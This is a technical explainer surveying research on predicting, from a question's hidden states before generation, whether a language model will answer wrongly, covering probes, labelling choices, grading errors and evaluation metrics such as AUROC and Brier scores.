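# Predicting from the question alone whether a language model will answer wrongly

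## What is predicted, at what moment, and how success is scored

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. A factually wrong answer presented as right is usually called a hallucination. Most detection methods examine the answer after the model has written it. A smaller line of research tries to predict the error from the question alone, using the numbers that the model computes while it processes the question. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) to make such predictions. Later groups found that a much simpler classifier, fitted to an unchanged model, also beats chance. The margin depends on the kind of question and on what counts as a wrong answer.

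### From the question to the first word of the answer

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) uses a test set built from a public table of cities. One question is "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?", and the answer is the United Kingdom. Before the model processes the question, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Country" is probably one token, while a rare name like Hungerford may take two or three. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers that serves as the token's starting representation.

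These vectors pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as adding to the vectors rather than replacing them. The layer's attention block adds information from the token's own position and earlier ones. Its feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately and adds the result. Information never flows from later positions to earlier ones, so the vector for "country" cannot reflect "Hungerford", which comes later in the sentence.

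A hidden state is the vector a model holds for one token at one layer. In the model examined in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), each hidden state has 2,560 numbers. If such a model had 36 layers, a 20-token prompt would produce 720 hidden states, and anyone building a predictor would have to choose among them. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) lists two common choices of token: the last one, or an average over all the tokens of the response. The average requires a response, so a forecast from the question alone usually relies on the last prompt token, which the model reads just before it begins to answer. Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues (2026) explain in *IntroLM* that this token is useful because each token draws on all the tokens before it, so the hidden state at the end of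 the prompt carries a summary of the whole input.

In a chat model, that final token is seldom part of the question, because chat software wraps the user's text in a template. The prompt typically ends with a marker that closes the user's turn and another that opens the assistant's. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tried several of these tokens at the end of the template and kept whichever gave the best forecasts in validation.

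After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last prompt token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks the first token of the answer. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it samples from the unmodified probabilities. The model then adds the new token to the input and repeats the process. Engineers divide this work into two phases, which *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) describes in detail. Prefilling processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first answer token. Decoding produces the remaining tokens one at a time, because each depends on those before it.

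### What exists at the moment of the forecast

The forecast is made after the model has processed the last prompt token and before it picks the first answer token. By then, the model has computed the prompt's hidden states at every layer and the probabilities for the first answer token, but it has not yet sampled any of the answer or any reasoning before it.

That last gap limits how accurate any forecast can be. If the model were asked about Hungerford many times at temperature 1, it might write "United Kingdom" in 70% of runs, "Ireland" in 20% and "Australia" in 10%. No classifier could tell from the question which of these the next run would produce. At best, it could estimate a 30% chance that the answer would be wrong.

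This number is the error risk: the probability that the model's answer to a given question is wrong, over the answers it might sample. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, make it the explicit target of prediction. In slightly simplified notation,

r(x) = Σₐ p(a | x) · wrong(a),

where x is the prompt, a runs over all possible answers, p(a | x) is the probability that the model gives answer a, and wrong(a) equals 1 for an incorrect answer and 0 for a correct one. For Hungerford the sum is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3. Lugoloobi and colleagues work with the complement, an expected success rate, which here would be 0.7. Other groups settle for a simpler target and ask only whether one particular answer is right. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues run their models at temperature 0, so that each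 question has a single answer to grade.

A pre-generation score predicts whether a model will answer correctly and is computed before the model produces any answer token. A post-generation score is computed from one or more finished answers. It can use the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, the agreement among several sampled answers, or the hidden states of the answer's tokens. Kadavath and colleagues studied one score of each kind in 2022. P(True) is the probability that a particular proposed answer is correct, so it requires an answer, while P(IK), short for "probability that I know", can be computed from the question alone. Miftakhova and Zaytsev describe this work as not strictly pre-generation because it conditions on a proposed answer, which is accurate for P(True) but not for P(IK).

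When a model writes out long reasoning before it answers, a prediction made before the answer is not necessarily based on the question alone. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) covers a classifier that reads the hidden state of such models just before the final answer. That state already reflects text the model wrote, which gives the prediction an advantage over one made at the end of the prompt.

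Two kinds of predictor recur in this research, probes and trained heads. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states without changing the model, so it can use only information that those states already contain in a usable form. The simplest probe multiplies each of the 2,560 numbers by a weight and adds the results. A trained head is an extra output attached to the model. Training it also alters or extends the model, which can reshape the internal representation to suit the forecast. Kadavath and colleagues trained the whole model along with the head. Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues added a special token to the prompt and trained extra weights that act only at that token, so the model's answers did not change.

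A forecast this early lets the system act before it generates an answer that it would have to throw away. If the error risk looks high, the system can decline to answer, look something up first, or hand the question to another model. Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues propose having a small model process the prompt and produce a score. If the score is high enough, the small model goes on to answer. Otherwise, a larger model takes over from the beginning.

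### What counts as a wrong answer

Papers in this field often use "hallucination" in the title but report a plain error rate. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers on text models, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and 23% distinguished detecting hallucinations from estimating uncertainty. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought the field should separate confident errors from admissions of uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so.

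Kim and colleagues sort wrong answers by asking the same question again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings. Suppose a model places Hungerford in Ireland. If it answers "United Kingdom" under any of the variations, the error is a semantic illusion, because the model can produce the fact but did not for the original wording. If it never answers correctly but expresses doubt at least once, they label the case expressed uncertainty and do not call it a hallucination. If it is wrong every time and never expresses doubt, the error is a confabulation. The labels depend on how many variations someone tries, since one more rewording can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, though in their tests the labels stabilized after about ten paraphrases.

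Scoring every incorrect reply as "wrong" groups confident errors with admissions of ignorance. In the experiments of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, the model Mistral 7B gave 1892 as the birth year of the writer A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. It replied "I don't know" when asked about a member of the German royal family. Both replies count as incorrect, although only the wrong date could mislead anyone. The "I don't know" replies also sat at the extreme low end of the probe's scores, which makes them easy to predict. When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 existing methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, the detectors similarly flagged expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors. So if a model sometimes admits ignorance, a good result at predicting "any wrong answer" probably comes partly from questions where the user would have seen "I don't know" anyway.

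Many studies grade a model's answer by comparing it with a list of accepted strings, which can mark a correct answer wrong. If the list for Hungerford's country held only "United Kingdom", a model that wrote "England" would get no credit. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) therefore warns against treating a failed match as proof of a hallucination. It also separates errors about the world from faithfulness errors, in which a model contradicts a document or instruction the user supplied. Trivia questions without a supplied document test only knowledge of the world.

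### Scoring the ranking

Suppose a predictor gives five questions a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning that a correct answer is more likely. The model then correctly answers the questions scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and gets the ones scored 0.6 and 0.2 wrong. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate the correct answers from the wrong ones. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and the correct answer has the higher score in five of them, all except the pair of 0.4 and 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

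The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is exactly the probability that a predictor correctly orders two random cases, one from each group. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses this interpretation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, though some papers report the value as a percentage. For predictors that output error risk, where a high score means "probably wrong", the same calculation applies with the two groups exchanged.

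AUROC has an advantage over the share of correct forecasts, which can be high even for a useless predictor. If a model answers 90% of a test set correctly, a predictor that always outputs "this will be right" is right 90% of the time. Its AUROC is only 0.5, because it gives every question the same score.

### Scoring the probabilities

A ranking is enough to find the riskiest tenth of a batch of questions, but a rule such as "decline whenever the chance of error exceeds 30%" needs calibrated probabilities, which match observed frequencies. Among questions with a score near 0.7, for example, the model should answer about 70% correctly. Kadavath and colleagues check calibration by sorting forecasts into ten groups of equal size and comparing the average forecast in each group with the share of correct answers. The average gap across the groups is the expected calibration error.

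The Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one number. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome,

B = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²,

where N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the forecast probability of a correct answer to question i, and cᵢ is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better, and a predictor that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25. The table below works it out for the five questions, first with the original scores and then with every score divided by 100.

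| Model's answer | Score | Squared error | Score ÷ 100 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.98 |
| Correct | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.007 | 0.99 |
| Correct | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.004 | 0.99 |
| Wrong | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.006 | 0.00 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.00 |
| **Brier score (mean)** | | **0.17** | | **0.59** |

Dividing the scores by 100 doesn't change their order, so the AUROC stays at 0.83. But every forecast is now under 1%, which is absurd when three of the five answers were right. This example comes from Van Calster and colleagues, who apply the division to a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Even a woman at extreme risk would then be advised against advanced surgery, and the AUROC would not reveal the problem. The opposite failure is a predictor that gives 0.6 to all five questions, which matches the overall success rate exactly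 but doesn't distinguish between the questions.

In practice, predictors often rank questions well but give poor probabilities, especially on a kind of question that their training data lacked. Kadavath and colleagues trained a head on trivia alone and then tested it on arithmetic. It ranked the arithmetic questions better than the trivia, with an AUROC of 0.928 against 0.864, but its Brier score was worse, 0.194 against 0.151. When they added arithmetic and two other tasks to the training data, the AUROC on arithmetic rose only from 0.928 to 0.987, while the Brier score fell from 0.194 to 0.042, so most of the original problem was in the probability scale. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports the same pattern for its probe, whose ranking carried over to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but whose probability scale did not. Some probes do not output probabilities at all.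 For example, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compute a score that is a position along a line, and they evaluate it by AUROC alone.

Brier scores also need careful interpretation, because they depend on how often the model is right. If a model answers only 5% of a very hard test correctly, a constant forecast of 0.05 gets a Brier score of about 0.05, which looks excellent, but an AUROC of only 0.5. Kadavath and colleagues give a similar warning about their own Brier scores on a set of hard mathematical word problems. No particular AUROC makes a predictor good enough to use, either. Van Calster and colleagues reject such a cut-off because AUROC doesn't reflect how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm.

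## Labelling the training questions

A predictor learns from questions whose outcome is known. To collect them, researchers run the model on a few thousand questions that have reference answers, grade its answers, and combine the grades for each question into one number, the training target. The target is specific to the model and the conditions under which it answered. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026), for example, gives each translation of a mathematics problem its own success rate, because a model may do better in one language than in another.

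There are three common ways to label a training question, with 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A greedy label is based on the answer the model gives at temperature 0. For the model that places Hungerford in the United Kingdom in 70% of runs, that answer is "United Kingdom", so the label is 0. A sampled label is based on one answer drawn at temperature 1, so it is 0 with probability 0.7 and 1 with probability 0.3. A soft label is the fraction of wrong answers among many samples, so it is 0.3 if three of ten are wrong.

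Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues labelled each question by whether the model's greedy answer was correct. Miftakhova and Zaytsev sampled 10 answers per question, and Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 to train their P(IK) head. Lugoloobi and colleagues sampled 50 from their smaller models but only 5 from the larger GPT-OSS-20B, to save computation. With 5 samples, the fraction of correct answers can take only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

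### Why a greedy label can mislead

The error risk is an expectation over sampled answers, but a greedy label grades only one answer, a*, so its bias is

wrong(a*) − r(x).

For Hungerford the difference is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, but the gap can be much larger. Suppose a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and spreads the other 90% over thirty wrong answers, at 3% each. The right answer is still the most probable one, so the greedy label is 0 although the error risk is 0.9. The reverse happens when the most probable answer is wrong but most of the probability is spread over different wordings of the right one. Miftakhova and Zaytsev argue that a probe trained on such labels may learn quirks of decoding instead of the risk.

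This is a bias only if the goal is to predict the risk under sampling. If the finished system runs at temperature 0, its users see the greedy answer, so the greedy label is exactly right. Other ways of running a model call for other labels. Lugoloobi and colleagues also label questions by majority vote over five samples, and by whether at least one of five is correct. A question with an error risk of 0.7 has an 83% chance of meeting the last criterion (1 − 0.7⁵), so a question that the model usually gets wrong would usually be labelled a success. Which label is easier to predict also varies by model. On mathematics, their linear probe had an AUROC of 0.84 for greedy answers and 0.76 for majority votes with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but 0.68 and 0.85 with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B.

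### The proof for soft labels

Miftakhova and Zaytsev prove that the fraction of wrong samples is the best unbiased estimate of the error risk, r. If T of N sampled answers are wrong, this fraction is T/N. It is unbiased because each sample is wrong with probability r, so the expected value of T/N is r. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) relies on the same property when it trains a model to predict its success rate.

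The rest of the proof shows that no other unbiased estimate has a lower variance. If the samples are independent, the probability of any particular sequence of grades is

rᵀ(1 − r)ᴺ⁻ᵀ.

This depends on the grades only through T, so T is a sufficient statistic for r. Once T is known, the order of the grades adds no information about r. T is also complete, which means that the only function of T whose expected value is zero for every r is the zero function. Two different functions of T therefore can't both be unbiased estimates of r. By the Lehmann–Scheffé theorem, T/N is the unique unbiased estimate with the lowest variance.

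The variance of a label based on N samples is r(1 − r)/N, where r is the question's risk. For a risk of 0.7, the standard error is 0.458 with one sample, 0.145 with 10 and 0.084 with 30. So even with 10 samples, a question with a risk of 0.7 will often get a label of 0.6 or 0.8.

### More samples or more questions

The theorem compares estimates made from the same N answers to one question. When N is 1, T/N is the label from a single sampled answer, which is also unbiased but noisier. The proof therefore supports avoiding greedy labels, but it doesn't show that ten answers to one question are more useful than one answer to each of ten questions.

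With a budget of 10,000 answers, a researcher could label 1,000 questions using ten answers each or 10,000 questions using one answer each. Miftakhova and Zaytsev derive a bound on the trained predictor's error for m questions with N answers each. One part of the bound comes from the limited number of questions, and the other comes from sampling noise and shrinks in proportion to 1/√(mN). Both plans have the same mN, so the noise part is equal, but the first part should be smaller with more questions. The bound therefore favours one answer per question, assuming extra questions take no effort to collect.

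Work on noisy human labels supports the same conclusion. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) recommends labelling many examples once each when examples are cheap and the labellers are good enough. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves a similar result for deciding which of two classifiers is more accurate.

But questions are often scarce, since each needs a trustworthy reference answer. Adding more may also stop helping quite early. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on 2,560 trivia questions and matched the performance of their full training set of 48,540. Their greedy labels had no sampling noise, so this result doesn't show how many questions a probe would need with sampled labels. Still, it suggests that someone who already has several thousand questions might do better to spend the remaining budget on sampling more answers to each one.

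### How much soft labels help

Miftakhova and Zaytsev tested soft labels on three datasets. SQuAD asks questions about a given paragraph, Natural Questions uses questions from real searches, and HotpotQA asks questions that require combining facts. The prompts included a source text, so wrong answers often come from misreading the text rather than misremembering a fact. The table gives the AUROC of a probe that learns how much weight to put on each prompt token, with greedy labels and with soft labels.

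| Model | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.654 → 0.692 | 0.628 → 0.663 | 0.544 → 0.625 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.770 → 0.802 | 0.690 → 0.712 | 0.581 → 0.588 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.852 → 0.857 | 0.790 → 0.815 | 0.748 → 0.748 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.739 → 0.770 | 0.729 → 0.741 | 0.601 → 0.655 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.732 → 0.780 | 0.702 → 0.716 | 0.633 → 0.633 |

Soft labels improve the score over greedy labels by about 0.027 on average, and no model does worse with them. For two models, the HotpotQA scores with the two kinds of label are identical to every reported digit, which is odd for separately trained probes. The soft labels also used ten answers per question, while the greedy labels used one, so the comparison doesn't show whether a fixed number of answers should cover more questions or give more answers per question.

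More samples seemed to help too. On HotpotQA, going from 3 to 10 samples raised the AUROC from 0.575 to 0.591 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.525 to 0.583 for Qwen2.5-7B. However, the AUROC for Llama-2-7B was 0.655 in the main experiment, which used the same dataset and number of samples. If two runs can differ by that much, a gain of one or two hundredths for a single model means little, and the consistent direction of the change across the table is better evidence.

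The gains disappear on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options. Soft labels cut the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.744 to 0.570. They raised it for Qwen2.5-3B from 0.500 to 0.536, but 0.500 is chance level, so the probe trained on greedy labels had learned nothing. I'd expect soft labels to help on multiple choice, where a greedy answer can be a lucky guess, and the proof doesn't explain the drop for Qwen2.5-7B.

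The plain error rate averaged 0.795 on SQuAD as a training target, while a target based on how far the sampled answers were in meaning from the reference averaged 0.547. Weighting each sample by its probability gave 0.778, but this counts probability twice because likely answers already appear more often among the samples. Other groups train probes to predict semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers disagree in meaning and needs no reference answers.

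### The ceiling on question-only prediction

Even a predictor that knew every error risk exactly would make mistakes about single sampled answers. Suppose half the questions have a risk of 0.9 and half a risk of 0.1, and the model answers each once. Then 90% of the wrong answers come from the risky half, and 90% of the right answers from the safe half. Now pick one wrong and one right answer at random:

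- With probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the wrong answer comes from the risky half and the right one from the safe half, so the predictor orders them correctly.
- With probability 0.18, both come from the same half. The predictor gives them equal scores, which count as half correct.
- With probability 0.01, the order is reversed.

The AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. If the risks are 0.7 and 0.3 instead, it is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. No score computed from the question alone can have a higher AUROC on those questions.

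*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) shows that if random grading errors flip each label with probability p, an AUROC of A becomes A(1 − 2p) + p. With perfect ranking (A = 1), flipping 10% of the labels gives 0.90 and flipping 30% gives 0.70. For a predictor that sees only the question, a sampled answer that is right when the model is usually wrong, or wrong when it is usually right, has the same effect as a flipped label.

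For any mix of risks, the ceiling is

½ + E|r − r′| / (4r̄(1 − r̄)),

where r and r′ are the risks of two questions picked at random and r̄ is the average risk. If risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ceiling is 0.83. An AUROC of 0.70 could therefore come from a perfect predictor of an erratic model or from a mediocre predictor of a consistent one. Estimating the ceiling from soft labels takes care, because sampling noise makes the risks look more spread out than they are, and the ceiling too high.

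The highest possible AUROC depends on how the test questions are labelled. At temperature 0 the answer is fixed, so sampling doesn't limit the AUROC. Kadavath and colleagues avoid most of the problem by counting a question as known if more than half of its 30 samples are correct, and computing the AUROC on those labels. In the example with risks of 0.7 and 0.3, a perfect predictor would then score close to 1 instead of 0.70. Their figures therefore aren't directly comparable with results on single sampled answers.

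### Grading the answers

The proof also assumes that the grades are correct. If a grader rejects 20% of the correct answers to a question with a risk of 0.3, the soft label approaches 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 instead of 0.3 as the researchers sample more answers.

The simplest graders compare strings. Kadavath and colleagues put ten example questions and answers in the prompt so that the model would follow the expected format. Miftakhova and Zaytsev accept any response that contains the reference answer, so a response that listed several countries would pass if one of them was correct.

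Text-overlap scores allow more variation in wording. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, and a common rule is to label an answer correct if it scores above 0.3. If the reference is "United Kingdom", the correct answer "Hungerford is a market town in the county of Berkshire in the United Kingdom" is labelled wrong, because its 12 extra words lower its score to 0.25. The wrong answer "United States" is labelled correct, because it shares one word of two and scores 0.5.

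*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares this rule with human labels on 200 answers, chosen to include cases where ROUGE-L and a model judge disagreed. People agreed with 40% of the errors that ROUGE-L flagged and 74% of those that the judge, GPT-4o mini, flagged. The detectors' scores also depended on the grader. Replacing ROUGE-L with the judge lowered the AUROC of one detector, which uses the probabilities of the answer's words, from 0.852 to 0.584.

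Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, checked more graders against human labels for 900 answers. Tuning the ROUGE-L threshold to match the human labels lowered it to below 0.1, and ROUGE-L then mostly made the opposite mistake, passing wrong answers. An entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, rejected 155 of the 166 correct answers from Llama 3 8B. This kind of grader penalizes true details that the reference answer doesn't imply, such as Hungerford being in Berkshire when the reference is "United Kingdom".

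Model judges can make the same mistake, depending on the prompt. When prompted to judge faithfulness to the reference, GPT-5.4 rejected 110 of those 166 correct answers. When prompted to judge factual correctness, it rejected 20, though it also missed 13 errors instead of 1. Its agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.31 to 0.78. Two people reached 0.81. Claude Opus 4.7 did well with both prompts, scoring 0.71 and 0.76. Llama 3 8B, a small judge, was less dependable. With the better prompt, it missed 117 of 153 wrong answers from Mistral 7B.

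Grading errors do the most damage when they are related to the predictor's score. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that unrelated errors pull the predictor's AUROC towards 0.5, while related errors can push it either way. Its main example is answer length, which affects both ROUGE-L and many uncertainty scores. A question-only probe has no access to the answer's length, but some questions invite long answers. The probe could therefore look accurate by predicting which answers ROUGE-L will reject, rather than which answers are wrong.

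Valjakka and colleagues recommend checking any automatic grader on a small human-labelled set. Ielanskyi and colleagues propose computing the AUROC separately with several judges and averaging the results. Using four judges instead of one roughly halved the variation in their estimates.

### Abstentions, discarded cases and lucky guesses

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in two of ten samples, gives a wrong answer in two and replies "I don't know" in six. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues and *The Illusion of Progress* count abstentions as errors, which would make the soft label 0.8. If only wrong answers count as errors, the label is 0.2. Leaving out the abstentions gives 0.5, because two of the remaining four answers are wrong. Counting abstentions as errors suits a system that looks things up whenever the model is unlikely to answer correctly, while counting only wrong answers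 suits one that warns users about false statements. Researchers can compute all three labels if the grader records abstentions separately.

Some studies drop the answers that are hard to grade. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, graded answers with ROUGE-L, an entailment model and QuestEval, which scores a text by generating questions about it. They labelled an answer only if all three graders agreed, and did not have people check the labels. Their predictor was right 84% of the time on average across 15 kinds of task, but that figure leaves out the answers on which the graders disagreed, which a deployed system would still have to handle.

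Discarding questions with intermediate risks would also inflate results. If risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, removing questions with risks between 0.25 and 0.75 raises the ceiling from 0.83 to 0.92 without any improvement in the predictor.

A correct grade doesn't always mean the model knew the answer. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". Of those 100 numbers, 74 are composite, so a model that picked one at random would be right 74% of the time. A predicted error risk of 0.26 would be accurate for that model, but it wouldn't mean 74% confidence in a known fact. Multiple-choice questions have the same problem, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided them for this reason and used open-ended questions about countries and years, where a blind guess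 is rarely right.

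## Fitting a probe to an unchanged model

A probe is a rule that turns a question's hidden states into a score. To fit one, the researcher runs the model on each labeled training question, saves the hidden states from one layer, and adjusts the rule until the scores match the labels as well as possible. The labels stay valid during fitting because the model doesn't change. Published probes differ mainly in how many weights they have, from a few thousand to about 90 million, and in whether they use one token of the prompt or all of them.

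### The difference between two averages

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use about the simplest rule possible. They take the hidden state at the last prompt token and average it over all the training questions that the model answered correctly, which gives a vector μ₁. The same average over the questions it got wrong gives μ₀. The direction from the wrong average to the correct one is

w = μ₁ − μ₀,

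and the midpoint between the averages is

m = ½(μ₁ + μ₀).

A new question with hidden state h then gets the score

s(h) = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖,

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The score is the projection of h onto the line through the two averages, measured from the midpoint.

Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of thousands, with an average of (2, 1) for correct answers and (0, −1) for wrong ones. The direction is (2, 2), its length is √8 ≈ 2.83, and the midpoint is (1, 0). If a new question has the state (2, 0), subtracting the midpoint leaves (1, 0). Taking the dot product with the direction gives 2, and dividing by 2.83 gives a score of 0.71. A positive score means that the state is closer to the average for correct answers, which has a score of 1.41, twice that of the new question.

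To turn these positions into probabilities, one would need to fit a curve from scores to success rates, using labelled questions set aside for this.

Computing the two averages from 10,000 saved states took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor, and nearly all the computation went into running the language models. But averages ignore how widely the states are spread. In the example, suppose the first number has a standard deviation of 4 within each group, perhaps because it depends on the topic, and the second has a standard deviation of only 0.5. If both numbers are normally distributed and independent, the direction (2, 2) gives an AUROC of only 0.76, because it weights them equally. The second number alone would give almost 1. Logistic regression, which adjusts each weight to fit the labels, could find the better direction, though it generally needs more data to do so reliably.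 Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues accept this drawback because they wanted to know whether a single direction separates right from wrong answers, and they acknowledge that other classifiers might predict better.

They tested six open models on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, using a prompt that contained three example questions with answers. They set aside 10,000 questions for choosing the layer, then trained on four fifths of the remainder and tested on the last fifth, rotating until every fifth had served as the test set. The table compares the probe with asking the model, before it answers, to state its confidence as a percentage.

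| Model | AUROC of the probe | AUROC of the stated percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.580 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.502 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.570 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.643 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.619 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.515 |

The probe's scores varied by less than 0.01 between the test fifths, so most of the differences between models are larger than the noise. The biggest model has the best score, but the second biggest is near the bottom, so size doesn't fully explain the scores. A text-only predictor did better on the same trivia for five of the six models, so these figures don't show that the probe measures the model's own knowledge.

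### How many labels the averages need

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained the probe on subsets of different sizes, repeating each size ten times. It worked well with 160 labelled questions, and its performance levelled off at about 2,560. This is largely because the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so going from 160 questions to 2,560 cuts it to a quarter. After that, the error is too small to change the ranking much. Larger models needed fewer examples.

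Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take the early plateau as strong support for the idea that the model represents correctness along a line. I think it is weaker evidence, because a rule built from two averages stops improving once the averages are accurate, whether or not the hidden states contain more information about correctness. The figure of 160 also leaves out the 10,000 questions used to choose the layer. Someone with only 160 labels would have to choose the layer with those same questions or copy the choice from a similar model.

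### Where "I don't know" falls on the line

Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" typically scored lower than those it answered wrongly. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore suggest that the line could also be called a confidence direction, and that a model answers "I don't know" only when its confidence is very low.

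The training method probably exaggerates this pattern. It counted "I don't know" replies as errors, so the average for wrong answers included the questions that prompted them, which shifted the direction towards those questions. A cleaner test would compute the averages from attempted answers only and then check where the "I don't know" questions fall.

### A network with gates

Ji and colleagues had gone to the opposite extreme in 2024, with a network thousands of times larger. Its input is also a single hidden state, from the last token of the query in Llama-2-7B, which has 4,096 numbers. The score is

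H = D(U(h) × SiLU(G(h))).

U, G and D are linear layers, meaning that each of their outputs is a weighted sum of their inputs. The network computes the score in four steps:

1. U turns the 4,096 numbers into 11,008 new ones.
2. G produces another 11,008 numbers from the same input, and the function SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) transforms each of them. It leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero.
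3. The network multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so G works like a volume control on each output of U. If U gives 3, a gate value of 2 turns it into 5.3, while a gate value of −2 turns it into −0.7.
4. D combines the results into the final prediction.

Gates let the network use a feature in some contexts and ignore it in others. For example, an unfamiliar name might suggest that the model will answer a trivia question wrongly, but matter little in a translation, where the model can often copy the name. A linear probe has to give the feature the same weight in both. Gating takes about 90 million weights (2 × 4,096 × 11,008), compared with 4,096 for a single direction. The network still took only 0.05 seconds per query, while generating an answer of up to 50 tokens took 3.37 seconds.

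The training data came from Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks with written instructions. Ji and colleagues used more than 700 of its datasets, grouped into 15 types of task. Forecast accuracy averaged 84.32%, ranging from 74% for dialogue to 96% for converting numbers between formats. These are shares of correct forecasts, so they aren't comparable with the AUROCs above. The language model also had its lowest error rate on number conversion, so always predicting success would have done fairly well there.

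The average excludes answers on which the graders disagreed. An answer counted as right only if it scored above the median on both ROUGE-L and QuestEval and passed the entailment model's check, and as wrong only if it scored below both medians and failed that check.

The network could also have succeeded partly by recognizing which dataset a question came from. Suppose a task type combined two datasets of equal size, one with an error rate of 90% and the other with 10%. A network that only identified the dataset could correctly predict whether the model errs 90% of the time, without telling hard questions from easy ones within either dataset. Ji and colleagues' question-answering type combines 207 datasets, and their sample queries begin with a task instruction such as "Given a scientific question, generate a correct answer to it," which would make many of the datasets easy to identify.

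Two of their results fit this explanation. Accuracy on question answering was 82.55%, but it fell to 73.32% on question-answering datasets that were absent from training. Some loss is normal on new datasets, so the drop isn't proof. On tasks that turn data into text, a single cut-off on the query's perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the wording is to the model, predicted the label with 92% accuracy, so the wording alone was nearly enough there. The most direct check would be to predict each dataset's usual outcome for every query in it, but Ji and colleagues don't report this.

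It's also doubtful that the task needs such a large network. Ji and colleagues tried an ordinary network without gates on four task types, and it was only 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points less accurate. They didn't test a linear probe, but Lugoloobi and colleagues compared one with a small network with one hidden layer of 256 units. The network was little or no better at predicting success when the language model answered without extended reasoning.

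Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReLope*, tested a much larger increase in classifier size, using models that answer questions about images. Going from about 1 million weights to 30 million raised the AUROC by about 2 points (0.02) on each of three benchmarks.

### Weighting every token in the prompt

The two designs above depend on the model having gathered everything relevant at the last token. Miftakhova and Zaytsev instead train a probe that learns how much weight to give each prompt token. They adapted this method, called attention pooling, from work on detecting errors in finished answers.

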